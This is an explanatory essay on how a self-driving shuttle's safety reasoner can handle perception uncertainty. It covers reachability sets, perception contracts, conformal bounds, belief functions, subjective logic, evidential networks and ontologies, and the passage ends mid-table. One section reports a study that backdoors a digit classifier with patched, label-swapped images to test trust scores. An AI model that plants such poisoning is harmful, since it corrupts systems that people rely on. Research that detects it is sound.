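Engineers can sometimes justify a limit on an error even when they can't justify a probability for it. They may not know how often the shuttle's detector misjudges a distance by half a metre, but have good grounds for thinking that in clear air it is never wrong by more than 1.2 m. If the detector reports a pedestrian at 10 m, the person is between 8.8 m and 11.2 m away. The shuttle needs about 6.7 m to stop, so if the person is standing still, it need not brake yet, even if they are only 8.8 m away.

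The strongest argument for this view is that a safety reasoner doesn't need the probability of each state if every state in the set is safe. Nobody has to estimate how often fog forms, or whether fewer people cross the car park when it does.

The guarantee also holds when a physical model is used to predict the next state. If the true state is in a set X, and f describes how the vehicle and its surroundings move, then the next state is in f(X), the set of everything f can produce from X. When f(X) has a complicated shape, a program can replace it with a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. The larger set still contains the true state, so the approximation can make the vehicle brake needlessly but can't make it miss a danger.

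*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) models environmental uncertainty and AI uncertainty in the same form, as unknown inputs to a system. The environmental input is a disturbance that affects how the system moves, and the AI input is a perceptual error that affects the system's estimate of its own state. The method checks whether the system stays safe under the worst combination of both.

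### From a reported distance to a braking decision

Reachability analysis computes every state a system could reach from a starting set, then checks whether any of them is unsafe. Suppose the shuttle keeps driving at 5 m/s after the report of a person 10 m away, and the person stands still.

| Time since the report | Possible distances | Can the shuttle still stop in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8.8 to 11.2 m | Yes |
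| 0.2 s | 7.8 to 10.2 m | Yes |
| 0.4 s | 6.8 to 9.2 m | Yes |
| 0.5 s | 6.3 to 8.7 m | Not if the person is at the near end |

The safety reasoner therefore has about 0.4 seconds before it must trigger a stop, unless another report narrows the set. Suppose the detector reports 9.8 m after 0.2 seconds. That reading allows 8.6 to 11.0 m, and the earlier one allows 7.8 to 10.2 m. The person's distance must lie in both ranges, so it is between 8.6 and 10.2 m. Taking the overlap updates the set with new evidence, as Bayes' rule updates probabilities.

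Pedestrians also move, and someone walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s covers 3.25 m in the roughly 2.2 seconds the shuttle takes to stop. The shuttle then needs 6.7 + 3.25 ≈ 9.9 m, which is more than 8.8 m, so it should have started braking earlier, when the reported distance was about 11.1 m. The detector's 1.2 m is AI uncertainty and the pedestrian's 3.25 m is environmental, but the two simply add.

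### Perception contracts

So far the 1.2 m is only an assumption. A perception contract turns it into a specification that engineers can test, by stating a bound on a perception component's error that holds under stated environmental conditions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives a set of permitted readings M(x) for each true state x. It must meet two conditions:

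- Conformance: for every state x and every environment in the stated ranges, the component's reading is in M(x).
- Correctness: the whole system meets its safety requirement even if the component returns the least helpful reading in M(x).

Together, these conditions guarantee safety in every environment in the range, however rare. They also trade off against each other, since a wide contract is easy for the detector to satisfy but may leave the shuttle too little room to stop.

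Li and colleagues wrote an algorithm that learns a contract from sample readings across a wide range of environments and computes the reachable states. If some of those states are unsafe, it splits the set of starting states, removes the environments where perception is worst, and tries again. It ends with either a range of environments in which the contract guarantees safety or a counterexample.

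The first test used a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point, in varying daylight and sun angles. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a safe range of conditions. All 30 test landings inside this range met the requirement, while 8 of 10 outside it did not. The algorithm excluded some conditions with nearly ideal daylight because glare from the sun hid the runway markings. In a second test, a simulated drone flew through a series of gates in fog and dim light. It succeeded in all 20 flights inside the safe range and failed in 19 of 20 outside it.

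The definition requires every reading to conform, but the targets in the experiments were only 90% for the aircraft and 70% for the drone. The measured rates were 92.4% and 72.4%. One of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, though it still met the requirement. The safety proof applies only to a component that always satisfies its contract, so it covers neither the aircraft's component nor the drone's.

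Engineers can also train a model to stand in for the camera and analyse that model instead. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes bounds on every observation the model can produce, every action the controller can take in response, and every state that can follow. The guarantee applies to the model, but Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that it remains an open question whether learned models of this kind are valid substitutes for the real environment.

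### From the reading back to the world

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a vehicle on the road doesn't know, whereas an inverse perception contract starts from the detector's output and returns a set that should contain the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small neural network to produce such sets as ellipsoids. The training penalized ellipsoids that missed the true state. It also penalized large ones, because a set that covers the whole room always contains the true state but is useless.

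A real quadcopter used this method to land on a pad that it located by camera. It had to switch off its motors inside a box measuring 10 × 10 × 5 cm. If the ellipsoid was too big to fit in the box, the quadcopter flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 runs. It failed in 9 of 10 runs with a version that put a tiny ellipsoid around every reading and so treated them all as accurate.

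The contract was only good for the conditions of its training. When Sun and colleagues made the camera images lag further behind, the share of sets that missed the truth rose from 0.19% to 11.05%. (They describe about 300 measurements per test, in which a single miss would already be 0.33%, so one of those figures must be off.)

A single ellipsoid suits a chair but not an L-shaped sofa, because an ellipsoid around the sofa must also include the empty corner. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) therefore uses several ellipsoids. Its network outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and for each one the robot must avoid the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the probability.

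They tested it on a simulated indoor robot with a depth camera, in 50 runs per type of scene. With a sofa and a chair in the way, the robot succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 76% when it used one ellipsoid and 70% when it used two. With two sofas, it succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 74% for one ellipsoid and 86% for two, so its lead over two ellipsoids was only two runs. Success meant reaching the goal within 500 steps without a collision, so the failures may include slow runs as well as crashes. In separate tests in these scenes, the sets covered over 99% of the obstacle points on average, so good coverage did not ensure a successful run.

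Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the set to correct the detector's output while the vehicle drives. They take all the states that could have produced the current reading:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. For the shuttle, it would treat a reported 10 m as 8.8 m. This provably keeps the vehicle safe if the true state is in the set and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

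They tested the correction on a car in the CARLA simulator that kept its lane and followed another vehicle. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception but in only 9 with learned perception, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe and kept the other 9 safe. Those 33 took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

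In the other 12 scenarios, the true state had at some point fallen outside the set. A Bayesian neural network had learned the set from data, and in tests on new data the set contained the truth 91.2% of the time. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, and another controller had none, so the controller also affects how much harm a wrong set does.

### People who may be hidden from view

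None of these sets covers a person the camera can't see. To account for hidden road users, engineers can assume that someone may be anywhere the sensors don't reach, moving at any speed up to a stated maximum. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) bounds the unknown starting positions and speeds with intervals, then computes all the places hidden road users could reach. A planner that avoided those places prevented every collision in three intersection scenarios and still got through traffic fast enough.

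*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect of a blocked view as a smaller set of safe states. The vehicle's physics is unchanged, but some states that would be safe with a clear view no longer count as safe. If a parked van hides people who could step straight into the shuttle's path, the shuttle has to be able to stop before it reaches them. At 5 m/s, it must start slowing down at least 6.7 m before the end of the van, unless it can see behind the van sooner.

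What the vehicle saw a moment ago can shrink the hidden set. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) updates the set H of possible hidden people at each step:

H₁ = R(H₀) \ F₁

R(H₀) is everywhere those people could have moved to since the last step, and the update removes F₁, the area the sensors now see as free. Suppose that half a second ago the shuttle saw that a 3 m gap between two parked vans was empty, and the gap is now out of view. People behind the vans, moving at up to 2 m/s, could have come at most 1 m into the gap from either side, so the middle metre must still be empty.

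*Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) makes this use of history stricter by keeping a possible hidden road user only if they could have followed a path that stayed out of sight in every earlier view. It then searches for the most dangerous trajectory that any remaining road user could take.

The sets make no assumption about how often people stand behind vans, but *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) points out that engineers have to keep them from making the vehicle too cautious. A more serious weakness is that the free area F₁ comes from perception. If the detector misses someone and the system marks that space as free, the update removes a real person from the set. The shuttle's detector misses one pedestrian in five in fog, so in those conditions a report of no pedestrians isn't enough to mark space as free.

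### Deriving a bound from past errors

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. In split conformal prediction, engineers set aside calibration data not used for training and record how far off the detector's distance estimate was in each case. The method works for any error distribution but assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that the past errors and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy this assumption.

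Take N past errors and one new error, and sort all N + 1 by size. Because they are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to be in any position. The chance that it is no larger than the k-th smallest past error is therefore k / (N + 1), or higher if there are ties. To get a set that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, engineers choose

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 95% set, α is 0.05. The table applies the formula to a person standing still whom the detector reports at 10 m.

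| Calibration errors | Position k | Bound | 95% set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 in clear air | 95th smallest | 1.2 m | 8.8 to 11.2 m | No need to brake yet |
| 19 in fog | 19th smallest, the largest | 4 m | 6 to 14 m | Brake |
| 4 in fog | 5th smallest, which doesn't exist | None | Any distance | Brake |

The last row matches the shuttle's actual situation. Its detector found four of the five pedestrians in the fog tests, which produced four distance errors. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds infinity to the list of errors, so the formula returns an infinite bound when there is too little data. Unlike the probabilistic estimate of the miss rate, this method needs no starting assumption, but four errors are too few for a usable bound, because they support at most an 80% set and a finite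 95% set needs at least 19 errors.

The detector missed the fifth pedestrian in the fog tests, so there is no distance error to measure for that person. Engineers could count each miss as an infinite error. In clear air, where misses are 2% of cases, a finite 95% bound would still be possible. If the detector really misses 20% of people in fog, no amount of testing would produce a finite 95% bound for fog.

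The same method can produce sets of actions, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues list planning with language models among its uses. Suppose a language model gives a probability to each candidate action for an instruction such as "wait by the entrance". Engineers collect 99 past instructions for which they know the right action, and score each instruction as one minus the probability the model gave the right action. If the 95th smallest score is 0.8, the planner keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. This set contains the right action at least 95% of the time, if the new instruction is exchangeable with the old ones. The robot can carry out the action if only one is left, or ask a person if there are several.

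### What 95% coverage leaves open

Coverage is how often a set contains the true value. A guarantee of 95% overall coverage allows large differences between conditions. For example, if fog makes up a fifth of cases, the guarantee still holds when the sets contain the true value 100% of the time in clear air but only 75% of the time in fog, because 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 75% = 95%.

The guarantee can also fail when fog is more common in use than in the tests. Suppose a bound covers 95% of cases in clear air and 50% in fog. Its coverage would be almost 95% in the shuttle's tests, where only 5 of 1,005 cases had fog, but 86% in the car park, where fog is more common.

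A guarantee for each reading doesn't cover a whole journey. At ten readings a second, 95% sets could miss the truth once every two seconds on average. Geng and colleagues describe the common remedy of dividing the permitted failure rate by the number of readings. For 95% confidence over 90 readings, each set would need a failure rate of 0.05 / 90, or about 0.06%. A finite bound at that level requires at least 1,799 calibration errors. They consider the resulting bounds too wide to be practical over long periods.

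Acting on the sets can also change the data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car that drives slowly while learning how pedestrians behave in front of it. If the resulting sets are small, the car can drive faster, but people may respond differently to a faster car. If they do, the old data are no longer exchangeable with the new situation. Collecting new data changes the sets, which changes the driving again.

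### Repairing the guarantee

One remedy is to calibrate separately for each condition. A separate fog calibration gives the shuttle its 4 m bound and stops good results in clear air from hiding bad ones in fog. But calibrating separately leaves less data for each condition, and the shuttle must detect which condition it is in.

Geng and colleagues divide the system's possible states into regions instead, since perception is often worse in some places than others. An algorithm chooses regions that keep the reachable sets small. They tested this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill using blurred images of its position. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller in total than those of the best alternative, a method whose bounds varied with time. Coverage was 95.2%, compared with 94.2% for the time-varying method. With only two regions, though, the sets were much larger than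 the time-varying method's, and the seven-region calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

On a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the best guaranteed distance from the wall was just over 21 cm, a small gain over the rival method's 20 cm. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) adds a safety margin within each region because a new controller can change the mix of situations there, and therefore the errors.

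Other methods adapt to new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) divides them into those that reweight the calibration data in advance and those that react afterwards. To reweight the shuttle's tests, an engineer would count each fog case about 50 times as heavily as a clear-air case, to match the car park's 20% fog. This is easy with two conditions whose frequencies are known. With camera images, someone would have to estimate how much more common each kind of image has become, and *Conformal Policy Control* calls this the main obstacle to using such methods in practice.

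A reactive method widens its sets after each miss and narrows them slightly after each success. If it widens them by 19 units and narrows them by 1, the sets settle at a size where about one in 20 misses. The vehicle must find out afterwards where the person was, and the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time. It still allows a run of misses when fog arrives, and any of those misses could cause a collision.

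*When Environments Shift* (2026) looks for bounds that remain valid when traffic density or visibility differs from the calibration data.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address the changes in people's movements that the vehicle itself causes. Their method starts with a bound wide enough to be safe however the vehicle drives. The vehicle then makes repeated trips with one fixed plan, and the resulting data give a new bound. Before switching to another plan, the method adds a margin for how much the switch could alter people's movements, so small changes of plan need only small margins. If the data give a bound of 1.2 m, and the new plan could shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 m, the next trips use 1.5 m. The team demonstrated the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, and believes these are the first valid safety guarantees for settings where people react to the vehicle.

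The method's formula requires at least 600 trips before each change of plan for 95% coverage, with 95% confidence that the calibration data aren't misleadingly good. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same approach to controllers that respond to the vehicle's state as it moves, and also adds a margin at every update. For the pedestrian case, engineers have to supply an upper bound on how strongly people react to the vehicle, and the margin is too small if someone reacts more strongly than that.

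## The evidential view: leaving room for "not known"

A detector that found 4 of 5 pedestrians in fog has the same success rate as one that found 4,000 of 5,000, but a safety reasoner has far better grounds for relying on the second. A second-order distribution records that difference, but its width doesn't affect a one-off decision. The evidential view treats support as a limited quantity and allows some of it to stay uncommitted. A component with little evidence leaves a large share uncommitted, and later calculations include that share.

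This works for both kinds of uncertainty. A fog forecast based on one winter and a detection rate based on five tests can have the same format, and an engineer can see how much of the result rests on evidence.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory of belief functions in the 1960s and 1970s. Probability divides a total of 1 among single possibilities, whereas a mass function m divides it among non-empty sets of possibilities. Mass on a set supports the set as a whole and is not split among its members.

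Suppose the shuttle's camera picks up a blurred shape that could be a pedestrian, a cyclist or a post. Some features suggest a pedestrian, so {pedestrian} gets a mass of 0.5. The shape also seems to move, which fits a pedestrian or a cyclist equally well, so {pedestrian, cyclist} gets 0.3. The remaining 0.2 goes to the set of all three and stands for "not known".

Two sums then describe the support for any set A:

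Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B inside A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that overlap A

Belief, Bel(A), counts the mass that commits to A. Plausibility, Pl(A), counts all the mass that doesn't rule A out.

| Set | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0.5 |
| Post | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist | 0.8 | 1 |

The safety reasoner mainly needs the last row to decide about braking, because it must stop for a person on foot or on a bicycle. A probability model would have to split the 0.3 between the two, even though the camera data did not support any particular split. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the evidence leaves open. If all the mass is on single classes, belief and plausibility both equal an ordinary probability.

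### Opinions from test counts

Subjective logic, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, describe as an advanced variant of Dempster and Shafer's theory, applies the same idea to statements such as "the detector finds a pedestrian who is there". An opinion on a statement consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, which is the probability to assume without any evidence. With r observations for the statement and s against it,

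b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

The constant W, usually 2, sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

| Tests | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shuttle in fog | 4 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Larger test in fog | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.0004 |
| Shuttle in clear air | 980 | 20 | 0.978 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

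An opinion also gives a single probability, b + a·u. In fog, with a base rate of 0.5, this is 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.29 ≈ 0.71. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown rate, with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. The fog opinion corresponds to Beta(5, 2). A probability model that treats all detection rates as equally plausible before the tests gives the same second-order distribution. So for a single statement, a probability model can represent everything that subjective logic can.

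Its practical advantage is that uncertainty is a number engineers can use in rules. For example, they could refuse to rely on any claim with an uncertainty above 0.1. A claim would then need at least 18 tests, so the shuttle would need 13 more in fog.

Uncertainty also carries through to combined results. If the chance of fog is known to be 0.2, subjective logic's deduction rule takes a weighted average of the opinions for fog and clear air. For the car park as a whole, this gives a belief of 0.897, a disbelief of 0.045 and an uncertainty of 0.059. The opinion for fog contributes 0.057 of that uncertainty, so further tests in clear air would barely reduce it. If the chance of fog were uncertain, it would be expressed as an opinion too, and the rule would include its uncertainty in the result.

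Gao and colleagues distinguish a lack of evidence (vacuity) from conflicting evidence (dissonance). With no observations, the opinion is (0, 0, 1). With 49 observations for a statement and 49 against it, the opinion is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Both opinions give a probability of 0.5, but collecting more observations is an obvious remedy only for the first.

These formulas measure only the amount of evidence. Five thousand tests on a single foggy morning would also give an uncertainty of 0.0004, even if fog on other days looked different. The uncertainty also depends on W, and raising W from 2 to 10 would increase the shuttle's uncertainty in fog from 0.29 to 0.67.

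### Updating a safety argument while the vehicle drives

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues, 2026) uses opinions to keep a safety argument up to date. Its example is a driving function that recognizes motorway construction sites. One claim in the function's safety argument concerns how well a neural network detects traffic cones.

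In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas turn these counts into a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The team then added more uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality.

Next, they ran the network in the CARLA simulator with a monitor for a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to a claim. For each frame, the monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the network missed, and counts a share of half or more as a violation. After every ten frames, it turns its counts into an opinion. Ten good frames give (0.83, 0, 0.17), and seven good frames with three violations give (0.58, 0.25, 0.17).

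This window opinion, ω_SPI, then updates the opinion on the claim, ω:

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

- The sign ⊕ stands for cumulative fusion, which adds the window's evidence to the evidence for the claim.
- The sign ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, which turns violations into support for a challenge to the claim.
- The sign ⊠ applies that challenge. It moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the support for the challenge, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

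Ordinary Bayesian updating would stop after adding the counts. Leaving aside the uncertainty added by hand, three violations in ten frames would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9547, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 test results. Herd and Heinemann want a violation to reduce confidence at once, since it may call for prompt action, and good frames to raise it only gradually, since a lack of violations is weak evidence.

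The drawback is that the opinion no longer matches any actual counts. Suppose the challenge moves a quarter of the belief to disbelief. Belief would fall to 0.72 and disbelief would rise to 0.28, the same opinion as for a network that had found about 1,756 cones and missed 694. Returning to a belief of 0.95 would take more than 1,100 faultless windows.

In one simulated scene, the network missed several cones, probably because other cones blocked the view. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered, and the opinion ended with less uncertainty but also less belief than it started with. In three shorter comparisons, repeated violations turned uncertainty into disbelief, a stretch without violations strengthened belief, and a brief night-time drive left some uncertainty because it produced too little evidence. The scenes show that the rule behaves as intended, but the team did not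 compare it with Bayesian updating, so it is unclear whether it predicts failures better.

The monitor relies on the simulator's record of where every cone is. A real road has no such record, so a second sensor or later human labelling would have to replace it. The method also assumes the windows are independent, but a cone hidden in one window may well be hidden in the next, and the rule would then penalize the same problem repeatedly. Herd and Heinemann plan to model this dependence.

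The definition of a good frame is also generous. A frame counts as good even if the network misses four of ten cones. A frame with no cones counts as good too, so driving along an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector.

### Opinions inside the network

The Fraunhofer monitor checks a network's output from outside, whereas *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches an opinion to every input, weight and neuron about whether its value rests on reliable evidence. Each neuron's opinion is the average of the opinions on its inputs, after each has been discounted by the opinion on the weight that multiplies that input. Discounting turns lost trust into uncertainty, so a fully trusted pixel that passes through a half-trusted weight contributes about half trust and half uncertainty.

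During training, trust in a weight falls if the weight keeps needing large corrections or if the training labels are distrusted. To test this, Ouattara and colleagues poisoned a third of the images in a set of handwritten digits by adding a small patch to each and swapping the labels of the sixes and nines among them.

| Test images | Correctly classified | Trust | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
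| Clean threes | 98.0% | 0.884 | 0.116 |
| Clean sixes | 97.6% | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| Sixes with the patch | 1.0% | 0.503 | 0.497 |

The trust score shows the problem with the sixes, which accuracy on clean images does not reveal. However, the team had told the system which labels and pixels were corrupt. In a separate test without information about the labels, trust fell from 0.998 to 0.682 when the team corrupted 10% of the labels, and stayed at about that level when they corrupted 50%. The score in that test could therefore be used to detect corruption, but not to measure how much there was.

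The opinions inside the network also did little to detect unusual inputs. Detection relied almost entirely on opinions about the inputs, which the team based on how well each pixel matched the training data. When the team replaced these with full trust in the inputs, detection of images from a different dataset fell close to the level of the network's ordinary confidence score. The input check also has a serious limit for a vehicle's camera, because it was barely better than chance on photographs of traffic signs, where objects don't line up from one image to the next as centred digits do.

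### When two sensors contradict each other

A vehicle with several sensors needs a rule for combining their masses. Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to the overlap of the two sets. Where the sets don't overlap, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the remaining products so they sum to 1.

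In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh showed how badly this can fail with an example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. In the shuttle's version, the camera assigns a mass of 0.99 to a pedestrian and 0.01 to a post, while the lidar assigns 0.99 to a cyclist and 0.01 to a post.

| | Lidar: cyclist (0.99) | Lidar: post (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: pedestrian (0.99) | Conflict, 0.9801 | Conflict, 0.0099 |
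| Camera: post (0.01) | Conflict, 0.0099 | Post, 0.0001 |

Only "post" has any mass left, and scaling raises that mass from 0.0001 to 1. The combined result is complete certainty that nobody is there, even though both sensors strongly indicated a person.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. The camera gave a cyclist no mass and the lidar gave a pedestrian none, so taken literally, the two inputs leave a post as the only possibility. Suppose instead that each sensor gives 0.98 to its preferred class and 0.01 to a post, and leaves 0.01 uncommitted. The rule then gives 0.49 to a pedestrian, 0.49 to a cyclist and 0.015 to a post, with 0.005 uncommitted, so the belief that a person is ahead is 0.98.

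This reply is sound but requires a lot from the sensors. If a learned classifier gives a cyclist a probability of one in a million instead of zero, the combined result still assigns about 98% to the post. Probability models have the same weakness, because Bayes' rule gives the same answers when the sensors are independent and all three classes start out equally likely. In that case, it simply multiplies the two sets of probabilities.

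Philippe Smets's transferable belief model leaves the conflicting mass of 0.9999 on the empty set instead of discarding it. There it can indicate that a sensor is wrong or that the list of classes is incomplete. However, when the model converts masses into probabilities for a decision, it leaves out the empty set and scales up the rest, which again makes the post certain. This mass therefore helps only if the safety reasoner checks it before the conversion. Other rules put the conflicting mass elsewhere.

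| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Belief in a person | Plausibility of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Smets | Kept on the empty set | 0 | 0 |
| Yager | Moved to "not known" | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moved to "one of the two sensors is right" | 0.9801 | 0.9999 |
| Averaging | None arises | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For the shuttle, Dubois and Prade's rule and averaging give the most useful results, but both have drawbacks. Like Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's can give different results depending on the order in which an engineer combines three or more sensors. With averaging, agreement between two independent sensors doesn't strengthen the conclusion.

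In subjective logic, cumulative fusion suits independent evidence and averaging suits evidence that overlaps. Ouattara and colleagues chose averaging inside their network because cumulative fusion would make wide layers look nearly certain just because they have many inputs. A camera and a lidar in the same fog aren't fully independent either, so treating them as independent would understate the uncertainty.

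### Networks that output their own evidence

An opinion based on test counts is the same for every foggy image. Evidential deep learning aims to provide a separate opinion for each image by training a network to output an amount of evidence eₖ for each class k. With K classes,

bₖ = eₖ / S, u = K / S, S = K + Σ eₖ

With three classes, evidence of 17 for a pedestrian and none for the others gives a belief of 0.85 in the pedestrian class and an uncertainty of 0.15. If the evidence for the three classes is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.75. The network processes the image only once, whereas Monte Carlo dropout may need 50 runs.

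The formulas look the same as before, but nobody has counted this evidence. Training labels tell the network which class is correct, but not how much evidence there should be for it. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves that for many common training methods, the ideal total evidence on familiar kinds of images is 1/λ, where λ is a setting that engineers choose, regardless of the amount of training data. With three classes, λ = 0.01 gives an uncertainty of about 0.03, and λ = 0.1 gives about 0.23.

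In experiments that trained networks on increasingly large datasets, accuracy improved but epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. A network trained on five examples of pedestrians in fog could therefore produce the same epistemic uncertainty as one trained on five thousand, which defeats the original purpose of the evidential view.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison. They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 separate training sets from a simple simulated task. They used the spread of the 100 predictions as a reference because it shows how much the result depends on which training data were available. Evidential networks did not reproduce this spread, and some showed almost no uncertainty for any input. Adding a penalty for overconfidence widened their ranges,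 but these still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Jürgens and colleagues don't claim that their reference is the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

Both groups accept that evidential networks can be good at flagging images unlike their training data. Flagging only requires the network to rank images by uncertainty, so the values don't have to be numerically accurate. As with the spread under dropout, a safety reasoner can use the uncertainty value once engineers have recorded how it relates to the detector's errors, but shouldn't treat the network's 0.15 as if it came from counted tests.

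Another defect, according to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), is that these networks stop learning from examples for which they output no evidence, which are the ones they most need to learn from.

Supporters have responded in several ways. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, remove two standard parts of the training objective, including one that pushes the network towards unlimited evidence, and report better results on several benchmarks. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret the evidence as imaginary observations in a Bayesian model. They concede that the uncertainty doesn't fall to zero even with unlimited data, because the method uses a single set of weights and ignores uncertainty about them. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026),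 which applies the method to click data, accepts the criticism and treats the output as a useful approximation.

Shen and colleagues suggest a more thorough fix. Engineers train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train a final network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. In their experiments, the final network's uncertainty did shrink with more data, and it was among the best at spotting unfamiliar images. Training the extra networks takes more computation, but the vehicle runs only the last one.

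Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test for any method that reports a distribution over probabilities. For example, a tester could take all the images for which a network gives an average chance of 70% that a pedestrian is present, and group them by how uncertain the network is about that 70%. If the uncertainty is trustworthy in Hoarau's sense, 70% of the images in each group contain a pedestrian. If 70% of all these images contain a pedestrian but only 50% of those in the most uncertain group do, the network fails the test, even though it would pass an ordinary calibration check.

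### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that an engineer considers compatible with the evidence. It gives every event a lower and an upper probability. Belief and plausibility can serve as these bounds, so any belief function defines a credal set. Credal sets are more general than belief functions, because an engineer can also build them from other information, such as expert judgements or the differing predictions of an ensemble.

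For the shuttle in fog, the lower bound on the detection rate is the belief, 0.57, and the upper bound is the belief plus the uncertainty, 0.86. The miss rate is therefore between 14% and 43%. If the detector reports nobody in fog, the chance that a pedestrian is there is between 0.8% and 2.4%. The whole range is above the 0.5% threshold for stopping, so the shuttle should stop.

Without a fog reading, the range is 0.24% to 0.55%, which includes the threshold. The credal set alone doesn't determine what to do, so the safety reasoner needs another rule. A cautious rule is to choose the action with the smaller worst-case expected harm. The worst case is 1.1 for driving on and 1.0 for stopping, so the shuttle stops, whereas with a single second-order distribution it would have driven on. It would also stop after every empty report, which makes the service useless until the shuttle gets a fog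 sensor or the engineers run more tests. With 4,000 successes in 5,000 fog tests, the range would narrow to values around 0.3%, and the shuttle could keep driving.

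## The ontological view: stating when a component may be trusted

Every calculation for the shuttle uses a column from its table of error rates, but nothing so far defines where clear air ends and fog begins. At a visibility of 300 m, an engineer could justify using either column. After an empty report, the chance of a pedestrian is 0.1% with the clear-air column and 1.2% with the fog column, so the choice of column determines whether the shuttle stops.

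The value 0.98 also means little on its own. A file that contains only the number doesn't show whether it is recall or accuracy, which version of the detector the engineers tested, in what weather, or which safety claim depends on the result. If a software update replaces the detector, the number stays in the file, and every later calculation still runs but describes a detector that the shuttle no longer has.

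The case for ontologies is that a safety reasoner needs these facts before it can use a probability, an interval or an opinion, and engineers can state them in an ontology. A program can then search the statements, check them for contradictions, and derive consequences that nobody wrote down. For safety, the most useful consequence is often that a number does not apply in the current scene.

### General statements and present facts

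Many driving ontologies use description logic, a family of formal languages for describing classes of things and the relations between them. Description logic is the basis of the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for writing ontologies. Engineers write general statements in advance that hold in every scene. These statements are called axioms, and together they form the TBox. While the vehicle drives, its software adds facts about individual things in the current scene, which form the ABox.

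Three axioms are enough for the shuttle.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SevereFog ≡ Scene ⊓ ∃visibility.(< 244 m) | A scene has severe fog exactly when its visibility is below 244 m. |
| SevereFog ⊑ ¬ValidatedScene | No scene with severe fog is one for which the engineers have validated the detector. |
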